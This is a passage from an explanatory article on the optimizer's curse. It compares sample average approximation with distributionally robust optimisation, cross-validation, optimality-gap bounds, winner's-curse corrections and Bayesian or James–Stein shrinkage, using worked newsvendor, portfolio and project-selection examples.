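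The result depends on which distributions the set includes. If the seller knows that demand lies between 0 and 100, a set with a radius of 59 or more includes every possible distribution. The seller then orders 75 and forecasts a cost of 75. That order is optimal only because demand happens to be uniform, and the forecast is twice the true cost.

The effect of robust optimisation also depends on the type of distance. *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* (2025) examines a newsvendor with a single demand record. The radius changes the order under the type-2 distance but not under the type-1 distance. For the costs used here, the type-2 order is the recorded demand plus 0.58 times the radius, so a record of 50 and a radius of 20 give an order of about 61.5.

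### f-divergences and the standard deviation

For an f-divergence set, give record i the weight (1 + tᵢ)/n instead of 1/n. The tᵢ must average zero so that the weights still add up to one. One common f-divergence, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, is the average of the tᵢ². The new weights raise the expected cost by the average of tᵢ times the cost on day i. This increase is largest when each tᵢ is proportional to the amount by which that day's cost exceeds the mean, which gives

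worst expected cost = sample cost + √r × standard deviation of the cost on the sample

as long as no weight becomes negative. Kuhn and colleagues show that, for bounded costs, other smooth f-divergences give nearly the same formula when the radius is small, after suitable rescaling.

The penalty is largest for decisions whose costs vary a lot from record to record. Their sample costs are the least reliable estimates, so a low sample cost is more likely to be luck. Adding a variance penalty directly can turn a convex problem into one that is very hard to solve, but the worst-case expected cost stays convex if the original cost was.

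Here is the same newsvendor with a χ² set:

| Radius r | Order | Sample cost | Standard deviation | Worst-case forecast | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SAA) | 60 | 25 | 33.2 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 25 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 42 |
| 0.025 | 75 | 28 | 10.8 | 29.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 78.5 | 28.7 | 7.2 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
| 0.5 | 79.6 | 28.9 | 6.7 | 33.7 | 37.9 |

An order of 60 costs 90 on the busiest day and no more than 20 on the others. A larger order makes the costs more even across days, and at a radius of 0.025 the seller chooses almost exactly the best order. The forecast cost is still well below the true cost, so here DRO improves the decision more than the forecast.

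This was partly luck. With records of 5, 10, 30, 75 and 100, SAA already orders 75, and a radius of 0.25 raises the order to 78.5, which adds about 0.25 to the true cost.

### What the worst-case forecast guarantees

Suppose the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − β. When it does, the true expected cost of any decision is one of the costs over which DRO takes the maximum, so it can't exceed that decision's worst-case expected cost. With probability at least 1 − β, this bound therefore holds for every decision at once, including the one chosen. Unlike a uniform convergence argument, this one doesn't require a measure of the number or complexity of the decisions.

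The set needs a large radius to contain the real demand distribution. That distribution, uniform from 0 to 100, is 14.25 units from the five records in Wasserstein distance, so a set that contains it gives a forecast of at least 67.75 for an order whose true cost is 42. With 101 records, the average distance is still about 3.1. A radius of that size would add 9.4 to a forecast that is only 0.74 too low on average. A radius of 1.7 would be enough to keep about 95 per cent of such forecasts from being too low.

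Kuhn and colleagues report that, with more than two uncertain quantities, the radius needed to contain the real distribution shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of uncertain quantities. With ten of them, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. An f-divergence set only reweights a finite sample, so it never contains a continuous distribution. Even if the newsvendor allows every possible reweighting of the five records, DRO orders 77.5 and forecasts a cost of 37.5, slightly below the true cost of 37.6.

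But the forecast can be safe even if the set doesn't contain the real distribution. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that a smaller set can work as a penalty on variability, and the forecast then needs a margin of only about 1/√n, but the proof usually has to limit the complexity of the cost functions, as it does for SAA. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) takes this approach for a newsvendor who bases each order on d features, such as customer profiles, and finds that a radius of about √(d/n) is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

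### The least conservative safe forecast

Adding a large enough margin makes any forecast safe, so the useful question is how small the margin can be. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) answered it in *From Data to Decisions* for problems with a finite number of possible outcomes. They define "disappointment" as the probability that the true cost exceeds the forecast. For a fixed decision, SAA's disappointment typically approaches one half as the sample grows, meaning that its forecast becomes about as likely to be too low as too high.

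Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as e^(−rT), where T is the number of records, whatever the real distribution is. They then compare all forecasts that depend continuously on the recorded frequencies. One of them is the lowest on every possible dataset, and it is a DRO forecast. It takes the worst expected cost over every distribution P whose relative entropy from the recorded frequencies P̂ is at most r:

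p̂₁ ln(p̂₁/p₁) + … + p̂_d ln(p̂_d/p_d) ≤ r

Here d is the number of possible outcomes. If the real distribution is P, the probability of seeing frequencies close to P̂ is roughly e raised to minus T times this relative entropy. When the relative entropy is below r, the dataset is too likely under P for the forecast to be lower than P's cost, but when it is above r, the dataset is unlikely enough that the forecaster can ignore P. Any lower forecast, even on a single dataset, would therefore break the requirement for some distribution.

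Suppose a machine breaks down on some days, each breakdown costs 1, and the firm has 100 days of records. If r is 0.03, the chance of disappointment is at most e^(−3), or 5 per cent.

| Breakdowns in 100 days | SAA forecast per day | DRO forecast per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The second row depends on the order of the two distributions in the relative entropy. Many earlier papers used the reverse order, which excludes from the set any outcome that isn't in the records. With that order, a firm that had recorded 100 days without a breakdown would forecast a cost of zero, however large the set's radius.

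Van Parys and colleagues prove that, for a finite sample, the probability of disappointment is at most (T + 1)^d e^(−rT). This bound is much looser than the one available for two outcomes. In the machine example, the looser bound doesn't fall to 5 per cent until there are about 517 records.

A fixed r also keeps the forecast too high forever. If the machine breaks down on 10 per cent of days, the forecast stays near 0.19 even after a million days, because the probability of disappointment must keep shrinking exponentially. A firm that accepts a 5 per cent probability of disappointment can lower r as it gathers data. With 1,000 days of data and an r of 0.003, the forecast is about 0.125. Kuhn and colleagues report that later work restored convergence to the true cost by letting the probability of disappointment decline more slowly.

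Sutter and colleagues extended the optimality result to parametric families of distributions and to some kinds of dependent data, such as Markov chains. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* extended the result to continuous outcomes. Relative entropy alone can fail in that setting, so the paper combines it with a second distance.

"Optimal" here means the lowest forecast among those that are safe enough. The theorem compares predicted costs and does not show whether the DRO decision has a lower true cost than the SAA decision.

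### Optimistic models can also beat SAA

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, found no guarantee that DRO decisions do better on average than SAA decisions. They also considered the opposite approach, optimising for the *best* nearby distribution. A single parameter δ is positive for worst-case models, negative for best-case models and zero for SAA.

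Moving δ away from zero shifts the typical decision away from the best one, which causes a loss proportional to δ². It also changes how much the decision varies from sample to sample and how much that variation worsens the expected result, which causes a gain or loss proportional to δ/n. Unless this second effect is zero, it is larger than the first when δ is small enough, so either a slightly pessimistic or a slightly optimistic model performs better than SAA on average.

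The best δ is proportional to 1/n, and the improvement is proportional to 1/n². Doubling the data therefore cuts the improvement to about a quarter, while SAA's excess cost halves. This is consistent with Lam's theorem, which concerns the leading term in large samples.

In their example, a seller buys at 9, sells at 10 and gets nothing for unsold stock. Demand is usually a little over 250, but one time in ten it falls below 250, by 60 on average. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 5,000 samples of 30 records. SAA earned 189 on average, and no worst-case model did better. The best optimistic model earned 193. (Their theorem assumes a smooth reward, and this seller's reward has a kink, so the simulation supports the idea but isn't strictly a case of the theorem.)

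The extra 4 comes with greater risk. In these models, the sensitivity of the expected reward to small errors in the distribution is proportional to the variance of the reward on the sample. Near δ = 0, this variance is always higher for optimistic decisions than for SAA's, and lower for pessimistic ones. If demand later changes for the worse, the optimistic seller stands to lose more.

The seller also has to estimate the right δ from the data. Gotoh and colleagues did this with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the records. Their estimate had the correct sign only 49 per cent of the time with 15 records, and 88 per cent of the time with 30. A seller with 15 records therefore has little basis for choosing between optimism and pessimism if average profit is the only aim. But pessimism gives some protection against a wrong model, which seems a better reason to use DRO than the hope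 of a slightly higher average profit.

### Choosing the radius

If the radius is too small, DRO gives essentially the same decision as SAA but takes more computation, and if it is too large, the data hardly affect the decision. In the two-asset example, a radius of 10 gives a worst-case expected return of −1 per cent, so an investor who could hold cash would buy neither asset, although both had good average returns.

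In large samples, the radius works much like the tuning parameter in Lam's theorem. Kuhn and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, the critical rate is again 1/√n, at which DRO adds a bias about as large as the sampling error. (For f-divergences as defined above, the penalty depends on √r, so the critical rate for r itself is 1/n.)

These rates don't give a number for a particular sample, and different methods can give very different ones. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) compared three methods on an artificial test problem with 1,024 samples.

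| Method | Radius | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical formula | 8.90 | Almost none |
| Bootstrap estimate of the distance to the real distribution | 0.129 | 34 seconds |
| Best performance on held-out data | About 0.001 | Over 1,000 seconds |

The first two methods are designed to produce a set that contains the real distribution, while the third is designed to perform well without that guarantee. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the radius is for. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) separates these purposes by tracking the radius chosen by cross-validation, the radius with the lowest test loss, and the smallest radius at which the forecast is high enough in at least 95 per cent of trials.

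A firm that needs a reliable budget should tune the radius for coverage. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does this by choosing a radius at which the worst-case forecast covers the average cost in at least 90 per cent of validation batches. If the firm wants the lowest cost instead, it should tune the radius for validation cost, but the resulting worst-case value may not be a safe budget.

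Instead of choosing a radius, the decision-maker can set a target cost somewhat above the lowest sample cost, as Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021) propose in *Robust Conic Satisficing*. The model then minimises how far the cost exceeds the target as the real distribution departs from the sample. A manager may find a target easier to discuss than a Wasserstein distance, but someone still has to choose it, and Ramachandra and colleagues note that earlier work used cross-validation for this too.

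### Numerical comparisons with SAA

Recent experiments mostly favour DRO when samples are small. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared Wasserstein DRO with SAA on newsvendor problems with 8 to 20 products and only 15 records, using 100 random seeds. DRO had a lower median excess cost for every number of products. A shortcut that approximates the DRO decision with much less computation achieved 85 to 110 per cent of that improvement. The benefit therefore probably comes from moderating the decision, and the exact worst case may not matter much.

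*A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) compared average profits over 50 trials at each sample size. Wasserstein DRO earned more than SAA at every size. A model that used only summary measures of demand, including its mean absolute deviation, earned the most with small samples, but both SAA and Wasserstein DRO overtook it as the sample grew. Theory predicts this pattern, because many distributions share the same summary measures, and such a model can't distinguish between them, however much data it has. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) likewise describes SAA as strong with large samples and moment-based DRO, which uses summary measures such as means and variances, as steadier with small ones.

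In portfolio selection, Ramachandra and colleagues found that their target-based model could improve significantly on both SAA and the Markowitz model. This fits earlier evidence that portfolios based on estimated returns can be improved considerably.

Some comparisons tune the new method using the true cost, which a real user wouldn't know. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) reports lower average cost and lower tail risk than SAA in tests with 50 records and 200 replications, but it uses the penalty that gave the lowest true cost for each sample. A method tuned this way can't have a higher true cost than SAA if zero is among the available penalties. The result shows that a good penalty existed, but not that a decision-maker could have found it from the 50 records. The 2026 newsvendor study handles this better because it separately reports versions tuned on the test data, as a measure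 of the best performance each method could reach.

Large-sample theory also can't always show which method is better. *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026) compares ordinary SAA with a truncated version on problems with linear costs. The two have the same limiting distribution, but rare events make their worst-case average excess costs differ. A method can therefore match SAA on typical large samples and still protect better against rare, disastrous ones.

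## Can fresh data, cross-validation or a formula correct the forecast?

A decision-maker who is content with the SAA decision can keep it and correct only the forecast. The simplest way is to test the decision on holdout data, which was not used to choose it.

Suppose the newsvendor chooses an order of 60 and then records 20 more days of demand. The order's average cost over those days is an unbiased estimate of its true cost, 42, because the new days did not influence the choice.

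A little fresh data can expose a very bad forecast. The firm that put all its money into about ten projects with perfect ten-year records expected to gain 1 per cent a year. In the eleventh year it would probably lose about half its money, give or take 16 percentage points.

With historical data, however, records held out for testing can't also be used to choose the order. Suppose the newsvendor has 100 records and uses 50 to choose the order and 50 to test it. The order's average excess cost rises to about 0.7, from about 0.4 when all 100 records are used to choose it. The new forecast is unbiased, but its standard error is about 3.1. Using all 100 records for both jobs would make the forecast 0.75 too low on average, but its typical error would be only about 2.3. In a small, smooth problem like this one, holding data out makes both the order and the forecast slightly worse.

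### Choosing again on the holdout scores

An analyst might test ten ordering rules on the same 25 holdout days and keep the one with the lowest cost. This is SAA again, as is picking a trained model by its validation score. If all ten rules have a true cost of 100 a day and their scores have independent standard errors of 4, the lowest score is on average 6.2 below the true cost. To remove this bias, the analyst needs a third sample to test only the final choice, or a correction for the number of candidates, as in the deflated Sharpe ratio.

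This matters much less in simulation, where fresh scenarios are easy to generate. *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Approximations for the Stochastic Knapsack* (2025) tests each candidate on 100,000 new draws. With that many draws, the lowest of the ten scores above would be only about 0.1 too low.

### The multiple replications procedure

A fresh sample estimates what a decision will cost, but not how much more it will cost than the best decision. Mak and colleagues used SAA's bias to bound this excess cost. The lowest sample cost is, on average, no higher than the true cost of the best decision, while a fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen decision's true cost. Subtracting the first from the second therefore gives an estimate that is, on average, at least as large as the excess cost.

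Their multiple replications procedure works for any candidate decision x̂, however the analyst found it:

1. Draw a batch of n new scenarios.
2. Run SAA on the batch and note the lowest sample cost.
3. Calculate the cost of x̂ on the same batch and subtract the lowest cost. Call the difference G.
4. Repeat for M batches, and calculate the mean Ḡ and standard deviation s of the differences.
5. Report Ḡ + t·s/√M as an upper bound on the excess cost, where t is the 95th percentile of the t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

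The bound holds with about 95 per cent probability if there are enough batches for their mean to be roughly normally distributed. Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, suggest about 30 batches, each of which requires solving an optimisation problem.

Since the lowest sample cost is too low on average, Ḡ is too high on average. Larger batches reduce this error, as the newsvendor problem shows:

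| Scenarios per batch | Average Ḡ for an order of 60 | Average Ḡ for an order of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| 21 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| True excess cost | 4.5 | 0 |

Mak and colleagues also considered using separate scenarios for the two costs, but using the same scenarios for both usually gives a tighter bound, because an unfavourable batch then raises both costs. With 30 batches of 101 scenarios, the typical 95 per cent bound for an order of 75 is under 0.6. Separate scenarios would give a bound of about 1.9, even with twice as many draws in total.

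A large bound doesn't prove that the candidate is bad. Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs via Sampling*, give an example in which the cost is ξx, the decision x lies between −1 and 1, and ξ is normal with mean zero and variance one. Every decision has a true cost of zero, so all are optimal. But SAA picks 1 or −1, whichever has the lower cost on the sample, and that lowest cost averages −0.8/√n. With batches of 25, the procedure therefore reports an excess cost of 0.16 on average. Larger batches reduce that figure, but adding more batches of the same size only makes it more precise.

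Another problem is that repeated testing gives a poor decision more chances to pass by luck. *Mixed-model Sequencing with Stochastic Failures* (2023), a study of car assembly, repeats the test with larger samples until the bound falls below a target, so the chance that at least one test passes a poor decision can exceed 5 per cent. Bayraksan and Morton noted that researchers had paid little attention to this problem, and proposed rules for when to enlarge the sample and when to stop.

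With historical data, the batches have to split a fixed number of records. A newsvendor with 90 records could form 30 batches of three, but the lowest cost in a batch of three averages 25, so even the best order would seem to have an excess cost of 12.5. Lam and Qian (2018), in *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging*, instead draw many overlapping subsets from the full set of records, run SAA on each and average the lowest costs. They estimate the standard error from how strongly each record's presence in a subset affects the result. Because the subsets overlap, they can be larger than separate batches, and the data doesn't limit their number. The method requires many more optimisations, so Lam and Qian recommend it mainly for small samples.

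### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every record for both choosing and testing, but never tests a decision on records used to choose it. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K parts, chooses a decision using all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The average of the K scores serves as the forecast for the decision chosen from all n records.

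The cross-validation forecast is slightly pessimistic because each tested decision is based on fewer records than the final one. Iyengar and colleagues show that, for a fixed K, this bias is proportional to 1/((K − 1)n). In smooth problems without constraints, it is about 1/(2(K − 1)) times as large as SAA's optimism, or one eighth as large with five folds.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K equal to n, so each decision comes from n − 1 records. This removes almost all the bias but requires n optimisations.

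An analyst uses 100 records to predict a quantity with a standard deviation of 20, aiming to minimise squared error. The table shows the average forecasts of that error. The prediction's true expected squared error averages 404. The last row uses the Optimizer's Information Criterion, the formula named in the title of Iyengar and colleagues' paper.

| Method | Optimisations | Average forecast | Average error |
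|---|---|---|---|
| Sample cost | 1 | 396 | −8 |
| 2-fold | 2 | 408 | +4 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 405 | +1 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 404.4 | +0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 404.04 | +0.04 |
| Optimizer's Information Criterion | 1 | 403.92 | −0.08 |

(The cross-validation rows leave out the one further optimisation that produces the final decision.)

### The Optimizer's Information Criterion

The criterion estimates the bias from a single solution and adds it back to the sample cost. For each record, the analyst calculates two things. One is the slope of that record's cost at the chosen decision. The other is the record's influence, meaning how fast the decision would move if the record received more weight. Then

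corrected forecast = sample cost − (1/n) × average of (slope × influence)

A record usually shifts the decision in the direction that lowers that record's cost, so the slope and the influence have opposite signs and the correction is positive. For SAA without constraints, the correction is the trace formula with estimates in place of the unknown H and Σ.

In the prediction example, the correction multiplies the sample cost by 1.02, and leave-one-out multiplies it by (100/99)², or about 1.0203. The two methods therefore agree closely on every sample, not just on average. Iyengar and colleagues prove that they agree this closely when the sample is large and the problem is smooth.

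Akaike's criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to compare models, is a special case. Its cost for a model on a record is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that record. If the model family includes the true distribution, H equals Σ, so the trace is the number of parameters, d, and the correction is d/n. Akaike multiplied everything by 2n, which gives the familiar penalty of 2d. The new criterion also covers other costs, penalties, constraints, DRO and methods that first fit a model and then optimise.

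The correction barely improves the accuracy of a single forecast. If the data in the prediction example are normal, the forecast varies by about 56 from sample to sample, so removing a bias of 8 hardly changes its typical error. The correction is more useful for comparing methods, because most of that variation affects all of them equally.

Suppose the analyst is deciding whether to predict the sample mean, m, or half of it. On the sample, the full mean always has the lower cost, by m²/4. But each record has half as much influence on the halved prediction, so the correction for that prediction is about 4 instead of 8. The criterion therefore picks the halved prediction when m²/4 is less than 4, or equivalently when m is between −4 and 4. If the true mean is 2, halving is better, and the criterion picks it about 84 per cent of the time. If the true mean is 10, halving is much worse, and the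 criterion almost never picks it.

Iyengar and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 samples. They used DRO with a χ² set and varied the set's radius through a parameter ρ, where ρ = 0 gives SAA. The best value was ρ = 1. The sample cost was too low and wrongly favoured SAA, while 5-fold cross-validation overestimated the cost. The criterion followed the true cost closely enough to find the best ρ. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed similarly but took much longer.

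In another test, with five assets and 100 samples, the analyst chose how tightly to limit the portfolio weights. Using the criterion, the analyst found the best limit in 65 per cent of 200 trials. The success rate was 63 per cent with ten-fold cross-validation, which took about ten times as much computation, and only 6 per cent with the sample cost.

The formula requires an objective with curvature, a nearly exact solution, and enough data to estimate the curvature. For problems that don't meet these conditions, such as neural networks with more parameters than records, Iyengar and colleagues suggest cross-validation or other methods. They also extend the formula to linear objectives by adding a small smoothing term.

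### Many small decisions with little data

Cross-validation works poorly when a firm must make thousands of small decisions with only a few records for each. If there are two records per product, a single split leaves only one for making each decision. In *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong (2024) avoid splitting the data by estimating how the lowest sample cost would change if the data were slightly noisier.

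Suppose again that ten options each cost 100 and their estimates have a standard error of 4. The lowest estimate averages 93.84. Adding artificial noise to every estimate, enough to raise the standard error by 10 per cent to 4.4, reduces that average to 93.23, a drop of about 0.61. The original noise must therefore have lowered it by about ten times as much, or 6.1. The actual bias is 6.16, and the small difference is due to rounding.

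The calculation also works when the options differ. A very small increase in noise rarely changes which option wins, so the lowest estimate changes in proportion to the winner's error. The correction therefore estimates the whole optimism, including any excess cost, but it requires roughly normal errors whose size the analyst knows.

The correction is very noisy for a single decision, but most of that noise averages out across thousands of loosely connected decisions. The estimate can therefore become more accurate as the number of decisions grows, even if the amount of data per decision stays the same.

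### Inference on a selected winner

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) use all the data to choose an option and then account for its having won. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe their method and test it against others.

Suppose two options have independent, normally distributed cost estimates with a standard error of 4. The winner's estimate is 95 and the runner-up's is 97. The winner could only have won with an estimate below 97, so its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off above 97. The method's corrected figure is the true cost for which 95 would be the median of that distribution. Among samples in which the same option wins, the corrected figure is equally likely to be too high or too low.

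| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's estimate | Winner's corrected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 95 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 95 | 95.7 |
| 97 | 95 | 99.3 |
| 96 | 95 | 105.3 |

The correction disappears when the winner is well ahead, but in a near-tie it can be very large, and the confidence interval can be infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid method, which calculates an interval wide enough to cover the true values of all the options at once, then uses that interval to limit the correction. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid was more stable than the resampling methods, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

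### The best correction depends on the question

Berman and colleagues distinguish two errors called the winner's curse. The *selective* curse, or optimism, is the difference between the winning estimate and the true value of the chosen option. The *global* curse is the difference between that estimate and the true value of the best option. The two differ by exactly the excess cost.

Correcting the forecast of the chosen option's cost can worsen the estimate of the best achievable cost. Suppose two options have true costs of 100 and 104, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. The lower estimate is on average 1.76 below the true cost of the option chosen and 0.80 below the cost of the best option. Cross-fitting splits the data in two, uses each half to choose an option and the other half to estimate its cost, then averages the two estimates. The result is on average only about 0.3 above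 the true cost of the option chosen using all the data, but 1.2 above the cost of the best option. The uncorrected estimate is therefore closer on average to the best achievable cost.

Berman and colleagues ran 20,000 simulated experiments for each of many settings, with two treatments and 20 to 100 people. Their recommendations for reducing average error were as follows:

| Aim | Equal options | Small or moderate difference | Large difference |
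|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the chosen option's result | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No correction |
| Estimate the best option's value | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| Choose the best option | Any method | Use all the data | Use all the data |

The bootstrap estimates the bias by resampling the data and repeating the selection. It doesn't change the choice, but splitting the data can make the choice worse. If the seller in the example above chose using only half the data, the average excess cost would rise from 0.96 to 1.23.

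A manager who runs an experiment to learn how far apart the options are can't be sure which column applies. Removing bias also tends to make an estimate more variable, so a company comparing a new web page with a well-tested old one may be unable to tell whether switching is worthwhile. Berman and colleagues often recommend shrinkage or no correction instead of cross-fitting when the goal is to minimise mean squared error, which counts both bias and variability.

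### Cross-fitting only the outcome model

Splitting the data works only if it separates testing from selection. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the 20 per cent of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Past records show each person's outcome only under the treatment they received, so the analyst fits a model to predict the missing outcomes. A standard "doubly robust" estimate starts with the model's prediction for each person under the rule. If the person received the treatment the rule recommends, the estimate adds the prediction error, divided by the probability of receiving that treatment.

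When Li learned a rule and evaluated it on the same data, the resulting estimate was too favourable by 6.9 per cent on one of the two main datasets with known effects and by 23.6 per cent on the other. A common precaution is to cross-fit the outcome model, so that each person's prediction comes from a model trained on other people. When Li cross-fitted the model but kept the same rule, the bias grew by 16 to 36 per cent in all eight settings with known effects.

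To see why, suppose the rule would treat two people, each with an expected outcome of 10. Each had a 50 per cent chance of treatment in the past, but only the first was treated, and that person's outcome happened to be 14. The rule treats people like these partly because of that lucky outcome.

- A model trained on the lucky outcome might predict 12 for the first person. The estimate for that person is then 12 + 2 × (14 − 12) = 16.
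- A cross-fitted model predicts 10, so the estimate is 10 + 2 × (14 − 10) = 18.

If both models predict 10 for the second person, the average is 13 with the ordinary model and 14 with the cross-fitted one, while the true value is 10. The cross-fitted average is higher because all of the luck is in the prediction error, which counts twice, whereas the ordinary model's prediction includes half of the luck, and the prediction counts only once. Neither version fixes the real problem, which is that the same lucky outcome helped to choose the rule.

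Li also relearned the rule on each training portion and tested it only on the people left out. This cut the bias by 58 to 92 per cent, measured against the true values of the rules tested. The method evaluates the learning procedure rather than the one rule learned from all the data, but the difference was small. Judged against that single rule, it still removed 89 and 69 per cent of the error on the two main datasets. Seven of the eight settings used the same people's characteristics with simulated outcomes, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other populations. In a further check on 11,400 pairs of twins with recorded outcomes, cross-fitting only the outcome model again increased the bias.

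## Do priors and shrinkage help?

Suppose an analyst is choosing between two projects. Project A has an estimated value of 2.0 with a standard error of 2, and project B has an estimated value of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5. A has the higher estimate, but if the analyst knows that projects of this kind are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a value of 2 would be unusual, and the evidence that A is worth that much is weak.

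Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* describes its remedy as "disciplined skepticism". Before seeing the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a distribution of plausible true values. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate, giving less weight to noisier estimates. The analyst chooses the option with the highest posterior mean (its average value given the estimates) and uses that mean as the forecast.

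If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

m + w(V − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Project A keeps a fifth of its estimate and falls to 0.4. Project B keeps four fifths and falls to 0.8, so the analyst should choose B. This is far from certain to be right, since B is really better with a probability of about 66 per cent. Over many such pairs of projects, though, the rule gives both better choices and better forecasts:

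| Choose the project with | Average forecast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| The highest estimate | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| The highest posterior mean | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Shrinkage can change the choice here because one estimate is noisier than the other. If all the options share a prior and have normal errors of the same size, w is the same for all of them, and the option with the highest estimate always has the highest posterior mean. For example, with three options and a standard deviation of 1 for both the true values and the errors, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but the chosen option has an average true value of 0.60. Halving every estimate corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option is chosen.

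### Why the disappointment averages zero

Choosing the option with the highest posterior mean gives zero expected disappointment, because the estimates determine the choice and the posterior mean is the chosen option's expected value given those estimates. No other rule based on the same estimates does better on average, since any option it picks has the same or a lower posterior mean. Neither result requires normal distributions or independent errors, but both require the assumed prior and noise distribution to be correct.

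The correction doesn't depend on how many options the analyst compared. *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug trials in which w was 0.2. Senn picked one of ten compounds at random in 500 runs, and the one with the highest result in another 500. The slope of the line relating true effect to measured effect was 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher results, but a given result was equally good evidence in both groups. Senn explains that someone who knows the prior already knows the whole population of compounds, so the other nine results add nothing.

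The guarantee holds on average over options whose true values vary as the prior describes. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), a company that tests many different product changes and launches the successful ones needs no further correction for selection, but a company that tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the favourable results does. If that change has no effect, results more than 2 standard errors above zero average 2.37 standard errors, and halving them still gives an average forecast of 1.19.

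The proof also covers a single choice, not a long sequence of choices that reuse the same data. In Hu and Tang's experiments on self-improving instructions, a Bayesian acceptance rule did not beat greedy acceptance.

### Learning the shrinkage from the options themselves

An analyst with many similar options can estimate the prior from them, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. Suppose 50 options have cost estimates that average 100 with a variance of 25, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. Noise accounts for 16 of the 25, so real differences account for about 9. The analyst should therefore keep 9/25 of each option's distance from the average, so an estimate of 90 becomes 96.4.

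The theory behind this began with a surprise. Charles Stein showed in 1955 that when someone estimates three or more normal means, using each sample mean for its own population is never the best method. As Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, explain, shrinking the means towards any fixed point can give a lower total squared error whatever the true means are. The James–Stein estimator for K means with a common standard error s and a target of zero multiplies every estimate by

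1 − (K − 2)s² / (V₁² + … + V_K²)

Noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true values, and their sum of squares gives a rough measure of the excess. If ten true means are all zero, shrinkage reduces the total squared error from 10s² to 2s². If the true means are far from zero, the shrinkage factor is close to one and the estimates barely change. Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 at-bats each. Shrinking them towards a common average cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season from 0.077 to 0.022.

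The improvement is in the total error, so an individual estimate can get worse. If nine options are worth 0, one is worth 10 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the total squared error falls from 10 to about 9.4, but the squared error for the option worth 10 rises from 1 to about 1.7. This matters because a decision-maker will probably choose that option.

James–Stein shrinkage keeps the ranking of the estimates when they are equally noisy, but the ranking can change when the noise is unequal. Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, found that empirical Bayes rankings differ from rankings of the raw data.

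With only a few options, an analyst may not be able to tell how much to shrink. A comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The nine labels have a variance of 71.5, of which the dice account for 66.5. An analyst who attributes the remaining 5 to real differences between the boxes shrinks the 60 to 49.4 and takes the accurately labelled box. An analyst who uses the James–Stein formula, adapted to shrink towards the average label, shrinks the 60 only to 52.0 and takes that box, which holds 45 coins like the other eight boxes with noisy labels.

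### Why this does not contradict SAA's large-sample optimality

Lam proved that the usual modifications of SAA can't improve the leading term of its excess cost. Yet James–Stein estimation improves on the sample mean, which is the SAA decision when the cost is squared error. Lam's result describes what happens as the number of observations grows, whereas James–Stein can help when there are many quantities to estimate and few observations of each. Suppose a firm predicts average daily demand for many products. Each product's daily demand has a standard deviation of 20, and the true averages have a standard deviation of 4 across products.

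| Days of records per product | Squared error, sample mean | Squared error, after shrinkage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 13.8 | 86% |
| 25 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.94 | 6% |

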